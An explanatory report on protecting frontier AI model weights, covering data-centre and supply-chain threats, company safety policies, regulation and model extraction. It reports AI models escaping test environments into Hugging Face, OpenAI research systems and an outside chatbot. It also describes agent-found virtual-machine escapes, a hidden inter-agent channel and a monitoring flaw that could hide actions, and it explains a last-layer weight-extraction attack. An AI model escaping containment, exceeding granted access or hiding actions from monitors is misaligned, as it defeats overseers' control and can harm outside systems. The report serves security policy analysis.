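Encryption and access lists offer no protection against drone strikes, which have already made data centres unavailable in wartime. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026). Amazon confirmed structural damage, interrupted power and water damage from the fire suppression systems, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building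 frontier AI data centers overseas*. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guard had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

A firm can prepare for the loss of a site by keeping a second copy of its weights elsewhere. But that gives a thief another copy to look for, so protecting availability can weaken confidentiality.

A state can also have reason to sabotage a rival's AI models when it has no reason to steal them. Thiergart argued in her 2025 talk that the incentive for the United States and China to sabotage each other's models would rise steeply if China caught up. She expects progress to accelerate sharply once AI systems do much of the research, so a leading developer that lost days or weeks then might never recover. Nobody has seen such an acceleration, and she admitted that the critical length of delay is unknown.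 Even without one, a state whose model is as good as its rival's could gain by slowing the rival's next model, though it would gain nothing by copying the current one.

She added that covert sabotage, even if its effect is only gradual at first, could cause poor performance, waste resources and set a developer back substantially. The developer might mistake the poor results for an ordinary research failure and spend months looking for the cause in the wrong place.

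### The parts of a site that can let an intruder in

A training site depends on a great deal of equipment that never handles a model directly. Each server contains firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine and runs parts such as its drives and network cards. Firmware operates beneath the operating system, so malicious firmware can survive when a technician wipes the server and reinstalls its software. Administrators also use a separate management network to restart and update thousands of servers remotely. An intruder who controls that network may be able to change the servers without logging in to them in the usual way.

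Cooling and power have their own control systems. AI chips produce so much heat that a site has to shut down soon after its cooling fails, and an attacker who can change the cooling settings can cause that failure remotely. WilmerHale, a law firm that advises data-centre developers, describes an October 2026 attack in which hackers took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets, raised the temperatures and forced the affected stores to throw away stock. The firm also cites warnings from American agencies that state-sponsored groups are already gaining access to critical infrastructure and holding it in reserve for a crisis.

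WilmerHale recommends keeping the networks for power, cooling, building controls and tenants separate, so that an intruder in one cannot easily reach the others. It also advises owners to look for backups that share a weakness. A second cooling system adds little protection against an attacker if it runs the same firmware as the first or depends on the same vendor's remote connection.

Vendors often keep remote connections to diagnose faults and install updates, and these can bypass the controls that apply to employees. WilmerHale recommends keeping remote access off by default and allowing it only with approval, a time limit and a log. People who come to the site need similar attention, because a technician who replaces failed parts can handle the hardware that holds the weights even without an account on any server. TEE.fail describes an attack that requires this kind of physical access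 and uses a cheap device to recover keys from sealed processors.

### Shared buildings

In colocation, several companies rent server space in one building and share its electricity, cooling and network connections. In the Lawfare analysis *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, Shah and Feldman (2026) warn that American and Chinese companies are leasing space in the same buildings. They compare this with a Chinese-owned facility near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming. American officials shut the facility down in 2024 because they feared surveillance.

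Shah and Feldman report that colocation accounts for more than 90 per cent of public data centres worldwide and roughly a fifth of global computing capacity. They argue that a tenant or technician with regular access could get around door cards and cameras, plant a listening device or swap in altered parts. Short-term local contractors often do the maintenance, and oversight is weaker abroad. Flaws in shared systems sometimes let one tenant see into another's environment or disrupt its work.

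RAND's experts gave attackers less capable than a state operation little chance of bypassing physical entry controls. An attacker who leases space in a colocation data centre doesn't have to bypass them, because the operator gives tenants access to the building. The attacker would still have to get from its own racks to somebody else's.

Together, the two figures suggest that shared buildings are numerous and mostly small, although one counts public data centres and the other measures all computing capacity. The largest training clusters fill whole buildings or campuses that a single company occupies. The largest firms' main training sites therefore seem unlikely to face the risk Shah and Feldman describe, that an American company "could be" training its best models one rack away from a Chinese tenant.

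Sharing a building with other companies is more plausible for inference, where a firm may rent space to be near its customers. Smaller developers are exposed too, because they cannot fill a building. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, which they use remotely. This makes flaws in the software that separates customers more important in that region. It is not evidence that Chinese technicians work beside American racks, because remote customers have no reason to enter the building.

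Owning the building does not remove the danger either. In *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Perrigo described a 2025 report that concluded that all the new American data centres were vulnerable, including those the big technology companies were building for themselves. A company with its own data centre does not share it with hostile tenants, but it still buys parts from suppliers and hires people to install them.

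### Why suppliers take years to secure

*AI Geoeconomics* (Collins and Bronk, 2025) quotes Simeon Gilding, who once ran signals intelligence and offensive cyber missions for Australia, on an exercise in which his colleagues imagined they could give orders to a supplier of 5G equipment. The officials concluded that they could do a great deal undetected, and could plausibly deny it if discovered. By then it would be too late for the customer to reverse billions of dollars of investment.

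The exercise concerned telephone networks and proves nothing about any particular supplier of AI hardware, but the problem of sunk investment applies directly to data centres. A buyer who starts to distrust a component after installing it in 50,000 servers has to find a substitute, test it and take the servers out of use to fit it.

Checking parts before purchase is slow too, because a single server combines parts from many companies, each with its own suppliers. WilmerHale advises developers to establish where each important item and its firmware were designed, made, assembled and programmed, and who will update and service it. Inspection on delivery gives only temporary assurance, since a later firmware update can introduce a new vulnerability. Moving production to a trusted country takes even longer, because very few factories make the most advanced chips and new factories take years to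 build.

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* reports that American operators raised their spending on physical assets by 40 per cent between 2022 and 2024, and plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The equipment they install now will limit their choices later.

Thiergart thinks there is no time to move the supply chain to the United States before the models become valuable enough for a state to make them a top priority. She therefore wants firms to design sites that can tolerate parts they cannot fully trust, and to radically simplify their systems so that there are fewer parts to worry about. This is reasonable given the time available, but it requires engineers to foresee what a compromised component might do.

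### Software and contractors beyond the fence

AI firms also run outside software that they cannot fully inspect. In 2026 OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in the source code in February, before anyone knew that it could help an attacker. They did not publish a new version at the time, so companies running the published version still had the flaw, however promptly they installed updates.

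Contractors also add to the people who have access to a firm's systems. ProPublica found that Microsoft had used China-based engineers on US Department of Defense contracts, according to the Washington Examiner's *Cloud partnerships with Chinese state industry poses grave danger*. This is not evidence that any engineer misused their access, but a customer that had carefully vetted its own staff might not have known to ask about these engineers. The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos in April 2026 also involved a contractor's access.

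A firm can write security duties into its contracts with suppliers and reserve the right to audit them. But it still can't monitor a supplier's systems every day as it can its own, so it also has to limit what each supplier can access.

### AI agents as insiders

Thiergart advises firms to treat AI models inside a data centre as a new type of insider threat. An agent that writes code, runs experiments or repairs servers needs credentials, just as an employee does. It can misuse them because an outsider has hijacked it, or because it pursues its assigned task by means that nobody authorised.

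The usual precautions against human insiders work poorly on AI agents. An agent has no employment history to check, and fear of arrest will not deter it. A firm may run thousands of copies of the same model, which are likely to share the same faults, whereas a thousand employees are very unlikely to share the same bad intention. Agents also work faster than a security team can review their actions. On the other hand, a firm can record everything an agent does, test it in thousands of invented situations before giving it access, and stop it without a legal dispute.

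The practical measures resemble those for staff. Each agent gets its own short-lived credentials for a single task and cannot approve its own requests. Anthropic began a company-wide effort of this kind in April 2026, after concluding that its use of agents had outgrown its access controls and monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company cut the number of accounts, both human and automated, with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. Internal services must now verify each other's identity before they communicate, and the computing clusters block all outgoing traffic by default. The default block restricts where data can go, which complements an egress limit on how much can leave. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy work.

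### The Hugging Face incident and what the firms changed

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test.

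Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models also entered four other services, which OpenAI did not name. More important for the security of weights, they broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*. None of these accounts reports that the models took any weights.

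OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then let each workload resume once it met stricter rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes fewer shared services, fewer standing privileges and stronger isolation for any program that runs code written by a model. The company also designed its network controls so that no compromised program could open a path to the internet by itself. It paused one kind of training for two weeks and extended its monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored activity.

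These changes did not prevent a second escape. On 20 September a configuration error let a model in training reach an outside chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reported that the improvements made after July had proved insufficient. Monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But the automatic stop that staff expected did not happen, and the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). Under OpenAI's August rules for the most serious alerts, staff were supposed to pause the activity if they could not rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

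OpenAI paused its frontier training again and resumed it on 1 October. It explained the new arrangements on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Frontier models no longer have live internet access during training. They practise browsing and using applications in an "offline world" built from stored web pages, and may communicate only with approved agents. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI will keep the restriction until better safeguards justify wider access, and that the company has not said what those safeguards would be.

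OpenAI also had teams of its most capable agents look for ways out. According to a company statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit without its monitors noticing. They did find previously unknown software flaws, ways to break out of virtual machines, and a hidden channel through which agents on the same hardware could communicate. OpenAI says it used these findings to strengthen its defences, and that it now considers such tests when deciding whether training can proceed.

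The clusters are still physically connected, because they need some connections to operate. Lowyat.NET's *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler said cutting them off completely would require stationing research teams at data centres around the world, and that he doubts the benefit would justify the cost.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed failures of a different kind. In three incidents, Claude models had entered real computer systems from an outside evaluator's test environment, where someone had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute, because the models had no barrier to break through. It conceded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and that its hardening work had overlooked evaluations. The earliest incident went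 undetected for about three months, and Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure, as Rep. Greg Casar's office noted in a letter.

Anthropic now requires evaluators who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to check that the test environment is isolated before each evaluation and to monitor the model in real time. Anthropic's own software blocks suspicious actions before they run. In October the company found further cases of models misusing real websites and restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

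### What the escapes imply for the weights

An agent that breaks out of a test environment has not necessarily come close to the model weights, which are protected by different boundaries. The agents also started inside with permission to run code, which most thieves would first have to gain.

Even so, the escapes should lower confidence in the protection of the weights. Firms contain agents and keep out attackers with similar tools, including virtual machines, network rules and permissions, and an error in any of these can let something out or in. A firm at SL3 is supposed to withstand an attacker who is already inside, as the agents were. They had no human accomplice or state budget, and they still got through OpenAI's research infrastructure, where it trains and evaluates its models. They had a different goal, so the incident doesn't show whether they could have taken the weights.

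The September delay shows how much the speed of response matters. The run ended up to about 168 minutes, or roughly 10,000 seconds, after the unauthorised access began. A thief sending out 1 megabyte a second for that long would get 10 gigabytes, or 1 per cent of a 1-terabyte model. At 100 megabytes a second, the thief would get the whole model in that time. With tenfold compression, 10 megabytes a second would be enough.

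OpenAI's later tests are better evidence of security than a list of controls, especially since researchers gave the attacking agents code and hints. But the tests examined whether agents could get out to the internet, and defences that prevent this may not stop an employee or a compromised supplier. OpenAI also reported the results itself. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI risks, found several flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes by late October.

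## What firms have promised and what governments require

Outsiders usually have to take a developer's word for how well it guards its weights, and the fullest public statements are the developers' own policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies published such policies after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. In most of them, the company promises stronger safeguards if tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon. These include measures to make the model harder to misuse and its weights harder to steal.

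### What five companies promise

The companies revise these policies often. Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 to 3.4 between February and July 2026. The table compares the versions the five companies published in 2025.

| Company and policy | Attackers it aims to stop | What triggers a higher standard |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (May) | Criminals, other non-state groups and basic insiders | A model passes a capability threshold, for example on chemical and biological weapons |
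| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April) | No grade of attacker named | A model rates High or Critical in a dangerous field |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September) | Those of RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on the ability | A model reaches a "critical capability level" |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February) | Hackers and thieves in general, with no grade named | A model's risk rates High or Critical |
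| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August) | A motivated non-state actor | One fixed standard |

Only Google DeepMind used RAND's scale, so its promises are the easiest to interpret. It recommended SL2, which means stopping a lone professional hacker, for models that could help with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks. It kept SL3 and SL4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Anthropic aimed higher than SL2 for models that could help with biological weapons, since its standard covers organised criminals. But a company can protect its models better than its policy requires, so this does not show that Anthropic's weights were safer. Thiergart said in 2025 that most people regard Google as a leader in security.

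None of the five companies promised SL5. Anthropic explicitly excluded states that specifically target it, and the sophisticated insiders described earlier, from the attackers its commitment covers. xAI's wording leaves out states altogether. OpenAI came closest to addressing how to secure the most dangerous models, saying it would halt further development if a model reached Critical before the company had worked out a sufficient security standard.

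Some promises also depend on what other companies do. Google DeepMind said its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, and OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. These conditions have some justification, because a company's restraint achieves little if a rival lets the same capability get out. But Stelling and colleagues warn that if every company measures itself against the others, they could all lower their standards. Meta set a different kind of condition, promising to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practical.

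Companies normally judge for themselves whether they have met their own standards. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations and the leadership decides, although the 2025 framework also called for regular outside security audits.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and the third version of its policy

Anthropic's policy went furthest in tying security to a model's abilities. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures, which it set out in AI Safety Level (ASL) standards. A model that passed a capability threshold had to meet the ASL-3 Security Standard, which protects the weights, or the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, which makes the model harder to misuse, or both.

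Anthropic first applied both ASL-3 standards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model passed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, though it had not established that it did. Version 2.2 of its policy, which had taken effect eight days earlier, excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the security standard had to cover. This made the standard considerably easier to meet, because an employee with access to systems that process weights is one of the more likely thieves.

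Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still commits to at least ASL-3 protection for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. The industry-wide recommendations say that developers should, at certain thresholds, give a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic says it will "strive to advance" these recommendations, some of which it had previously presented as its own commitments.

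Security against states was part of the reason. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's announcement, reports that the company cited RAND's judgement that protection against the most capable attackers was not yet possible and would need help from the national security community. Anthropic also cited slow government action and a political climate that favoured competitiveness. A company that has promised to stop until it can keep out the strongest states might have to stop for years while its competitors carry on.

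Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complained that Anthropic's new policy abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company could not give enough assurance about risk. His list of complaints, reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also covers a separate "frontier compliance framework" that he calls weaker because it does not bind Anthropic to anything on internal deployments. Models that a company uses internally can be its most capable, and their weights are as attractive to a thief as those of a model on sale.

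Anthropic has replaced some of its old commitments with periodic Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap that sets dated goals. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes rules for choosing external reviewers of those reports and for what the reviewers may see. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists one goal, set in February 2026, to build a better internal method for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters by January 2027. The company said it had moderate confidence of success, and declared the goal complete on 6 October. The page keeps the original wording of each former goal, so readers can see whether the company has made one easier. Anthropic is not obliged to stop anything if it misses a goal.

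Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) mainly assesses whether the company's own models might cause harm. It covers weight security in an appendix on monitoring internal model use, alongside sandboxing and code review. According to thezvi, METR questioned the methodology of a Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low. A reviewer's agreement with such an argument is not a test of whether a thief could reach the weights.

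Anthropic has gone beyond its policy in one respect. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model from November to January, partly to improve the protection of its weights. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that Anthropic has built highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more of its research into similar environments. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

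Amodei noted that only a few months often separate the leading American firms, so a delay of at least six weeks is a significant sacrifice. The delay is therefore better evidence of effort than a published promise is, but it is weaker evidence of results. Many of the 18,000 fixes could be trivial, and the company itself set the standard, decided when it had fallen short and will decide when it has done enough.

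### What outsiders have measured

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored each of the twelve policies on 65 weighted criteria taken from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Each of the 780 scores comes with quotations and a reason.

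Anthropic scored highest overall with 34 per cent, the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could close much of the shortfall by matching promises that competitors have already made. Independent oversight was especially weak. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero.

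The scores rate written policies, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than its policy says. They also acknowledge that they mostly assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that scoring involves judgement. A company with excellent security would score badly if its policy were vague, and a detailed policy could score well even if staff ignored it. Protection of the weights is also only part of the "treating risks" group. The study dates from 2025, so Anthropic's score of 34 per cent refers to its policy before version 3.

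The public has only estimates of the level of security that companies have reached. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3, though a few of the most advanced might have begun on SL4 and some were much lower. The break-ins and escapes of 2026 suggest that even the better-protected firms had gaps at the time, but none of these incidents tested a firm's whole defence of its weights.

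No developer has published an outside audit that rates its security on RAND's scale. Several hold ordinary security certificates such as SOC 2, for which an accountant examines a company's controls. These can show that a firm reviews access rights as it says it does, but not whether it could keep out a criminal syndicate, let alone a foreign intelligence service. METR and Redwood Research's review of OpenAI went deeper, but it concerned the monitoring of AI agents.

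### Binding rules in California, New York and the European Union

Governments have begun to turn the voluntary policies into legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, including for models they use only internally. The framework must explain how the company secures unreleased weights against copying or alteration by insiders and outsiders. Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

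The law does not say how good the security must be. Companies have a reason to promise less, because a promise of "appropriate" security is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to keep out leading states. The fine is also tiny compared with the value of a frontier model.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. A company that discovered a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model could therefore stay silent without breaking this rule.

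New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's approach, after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to the original bill. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The EU's AI Act goes further on security, requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to give the model and its physical infrastructure an adequate level of cybersecurity. A provider can show that it complies by signing the Act's code of practice, published in July 2025. Signatories must state which attackers their defences should stop, and these must include insiders and non-state outsiders. They must also report a serious breach, including the copying of weights, within five days of learning of it, even if nobody has been hurt.

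The code exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than some model that anyone can download. A GPT-4-class model is exempt today. The drafters evidently accepted that there is little point in making a company guard a capability that is already publicly available.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it must show its compliance with the Act in some other way. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, and made requests about security practices that same month. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the largest companies, that is a much stronger incentive than either state law provides. Much still depends on what the Commission accepts as "adequate", since neither the Act nor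 the code specifies that adequate security must withstand attackers as capable as OC4 or OC5.

### Export controls on closed weights

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued an export rule requiring a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models abroad. The rule covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and exempted open-weight models. It also set security conditions for foreign data centres that would hold American weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to start complying.

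Such a rule mainly governs lawful transfers. Thieves would ignore the licence requirement, so the rule would have reduced theft chiefly by keeping weights out of poorly protected data centres. After it was withdrawn, companies and their customers were left to set the security conditions for those data centres themselves.

In the second case, in June 2026, the administration cited national security and ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models immediately, according to *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI models*, a Reuters story published by CNA. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, says that researchers had found ways around the models' safeguards, and calls the order the first American export control applied directly to model weights. That is true only because the 2025 rule never came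 into operation.

Government action took two of America's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days in June, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. The Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards, according to Zimmermann (2026) in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*. The order dealt with what customers could get the models to do, and nobody has suggested that Anthropic was guarding the weights badly. But it shows that the government can already force a single company to act within days, even though it has set no general standard.

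### Federal help for companies that want it

The administration issued two directives on AI security in June 2026. Executive order 14409, signed on 2 June, concerns models that are unusually good at hacking. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which of them count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government early access, for up to 30 days according to Mondaq's *New AI Executive Order Calls For Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* explains that this should leave time to fix any flaws the review finds before the model's public release. The order expressly rules out its use as a basis for compulsory licensing, as National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* notes.

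Companies may be under more pressure to take part than the word "voluntary" suggests. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, noted on 13 October that the administration had not published its framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. A company that has seen the government take two of a competitor's models offline may not feel free to decline an invitation to take part. The order is about examining models before release, so a company could take part without protecting its weights any better.

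The second directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), deals with theft more directly. It tells the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies to partner with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced American AI. The government may share intelligence about threats, take part in joint exercises that attack AI systems, help vet staff, and improve the physical and digital security of data centres. It may also support security research that companies cannot do alone, and offer technical help like that given to defence contractors. The memorandum, dated 6 June, gave the agencies 120 days, until 4 October.

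Companies can buy firewalls themselves, but they need government help to learn that a foreign service has approached one of their engineers or tampered with a supplier's firmware. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* makes a similar case for government help, on the grounds that the government has intelligence and long experience of cybersecurity that the companies lack.

However, a company can decline the help without breaking any rule, and everything in the memorandum is subject to available funds. A separate clause orders baseline security practices for AI, but only for the "national security enterprise", meaning the defence department, the intelligence agencies and other bodies that run national security systems. The clause covers a developer's commercial clusters only if a government contract brings them in.

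In September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, also signed a voluntary accord with the president. The accord is 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls for the industry to police itself* (2026). David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the newspaper that it was "no substitute for hard law". In December the signatories agreed on deadlines of 31 December 2026 for hiring an external auditor to monitor model safety and 31 January 2027 for having minimum internal controls in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The controls are meant to stop models from entering other systems unexpectedly. An auditor could also help with the security of weights, but the published terms do not require an audit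 of it.

### Questions and proposals from Washington

On 30 September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to ask for information that no law requires the companies to disclose. Alper reports that Khanna requested data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights, and details of their defences. Khanna argued that a country's security had never before depended so much on the cybersecurity of a handful of companies. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, and no replies have become public. A letter from one member of Congress does not compel an answer, and a company might reasonably prefer to describe its defences in private.

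In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese AI models whose recommendations include sharing threat information and strengthening defences. Ten days later, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argued in the Just Security article *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the government must treat the security of frontier developers as its own national security responsibility, not as a private business decision. That would reverse the approach of NSPM-11, under which a company decides whether it wants protection.

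A president who tried to impose duties without Congress would have uncertain legal authority. An analysis in Lawfare of whether a president could require models to be vetted lists three possible laws and quickly dismisses two. That leaves the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Securing weights is a different duty from vetting models, but an order requiring it would face the same question of authority.

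Other proposals rely on incentives. The think tank IFP (2025) wants the government to make protection against states "a sensible commercial decision" by tying support for sites and energy to it. Thiergart suggests cheaper power or exemptions from building rules for companies that reach a given security level. IAPS's *After Mythos* proposes that the NSA extend its existing industry partnerships to sites holding frontier weights, and that agencies and companies run a small pilot of highly secure inference to find out what it costs. The pilot seems worth doing under any policy, because nobody yet knows how much a strict standard would slow a real service.

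*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) makes the most far-reaching proposal. Within six months, federal agencies and laboratories would define hazard levels for AI models, modeled on those for nuclear sites and biological laboratories. Each level would have its own mandatory safeguards, and independent examiners working inside the companies would check them.

Some developers now ask for binding rules. Amodei's proposal of 30 November would require assessments of security risk before a company trains a new frontier model or uses one internally. OpenAI backed annual independent audits in an October letter to California's governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September, a bipartisan group of senators discussed a power to block unsafe models, but Congress left for the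 election break and had not acted by late October.

### Should security be mandatory?

The main argument for compulsion is that a stolen model harms people other than its owner. Suppose a measure costs $100 million and lowers the chance of theft by 2 percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $2 billion, the measure is worth $40 million to it:

0.02 × $2 billion = $40 million

The company will rationally decline to pay. If the theft would cost society as a whole $20 billion, the measure is worth $400 million and somebody should pay for it. These figures are invented, but public losses do exceed private ones wherever a thief could use the model to attack third parties.

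Competition widens the gap, because a company that restricts its researchers' access to weights may fall behind one that does not, while a common rule slows them all. According to a 2025 article in War on the Rocks, secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while models advance in months. If the government waits for a major theft before it sets a standard, companies will already have built many of the sites that the standard should have governed.

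Opponents reply that the companies already have strong reasons to guard their most valuable asset and to keep it from China. This argument is persuasive for theft by ordinary criminals, since a company bears much of the loss if its model leaks and customers can use it for free. It is weaker for quiet theft by a state, because the company might lose few customers or none.

A second objection concerns what a rule would require. Thiergart says that government clearances are too slow, and that the strict division of information used in secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much to be practical. A detailed list of measures would also go out of date quickly and encourage the box-ticking that critics of graded standards complain about. These are good reasons not to copy the rules for classified work, but much weaker reasons not to require companies to let skilled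 outsiders attempt a theft and then fix the weaknesses they find.

Giving the government so much control also carries risks. In *Locked Down*, Leicht accepts that the security risks are real but fears that frontier AI will end up in the hands of intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that lawmakers avoid rules that put more cautious companies at a disadvantage or create an apparatus that someone could misuse to concentrate power. An inspector with access to every developer's defences would be a valuable target for foreign spies, and an official with the power to close a cluster on security grounds might use it for political reasons.

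These objections favour narrow duties over a general power to license models. Confidential reporting of every known theft of frontier weights would cost little and would close the gap in California's law. Independent break-in tests would cost more, but would replace guesses such as Thiergart's with evidence. A legal requirement to reach SL5 would be premature, because nobody has yet shown that a working AI company can meet it. The leading companies say they already stop organised criminals, so a legal requirement to do so would mainly add the burden of proving it.

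## Copying a model through its answers and its makers' know-how

A competitor can reproduce much of what a model does without stealing its weight file. Each answer depends on the weights, so a customer who collects enough answers can calculate some of the weights, which is called model extraction. A customer can also train a second model to imitate the first one's answers, which is called distillation. And a competitor that learns the developer's training methods, known as algorithmic insights, can use them on its own chips. Two-person approval and egress limits protect the weight file, but they do little to stop a firm from buying answers or hiring someone who knows how the model was trained.

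### Recovering weights from answers

Ordinary paid access was once enough to recover part of a commercial model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, spent under $20 to recover the whole last layer of ada and babbage, two small OpenAI models. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, a model OpenAI used in ChatGPT, and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries.

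The attack worked because the last layer is simple. By that point the model has reduced the prompt to a list of d numbers, h. The last layer is a table W with one row for each of the V tokens the model can produce, and it gives every token a score:

z = W × h

V is usually in the tens of thousands or more, while d is much smaller. A full set of scores contains V numbers, but only d of them can vary independently. Someone who collects the scores for slightly more than d prompts can find d with a standard algebraic method called singular value decomposition. This gave 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, which nobody outside OpenAI had been able to confirm. The same calculation recovers W, but with its columns mixed together in an unknown way. The mixing doesn't change the scores, for the same reason that a server can disguise its weights by inserting a matrix and its inverse.

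OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers reported the attack. The attack combined a feature that reported the probabilities of the most likely tokens with one that let customers raise the score of any token. A provider can block it by no longer letting customers use the two features together, and few honest customers need both. A provider can instead make the attack more expensive by adding noise to the probabilities.

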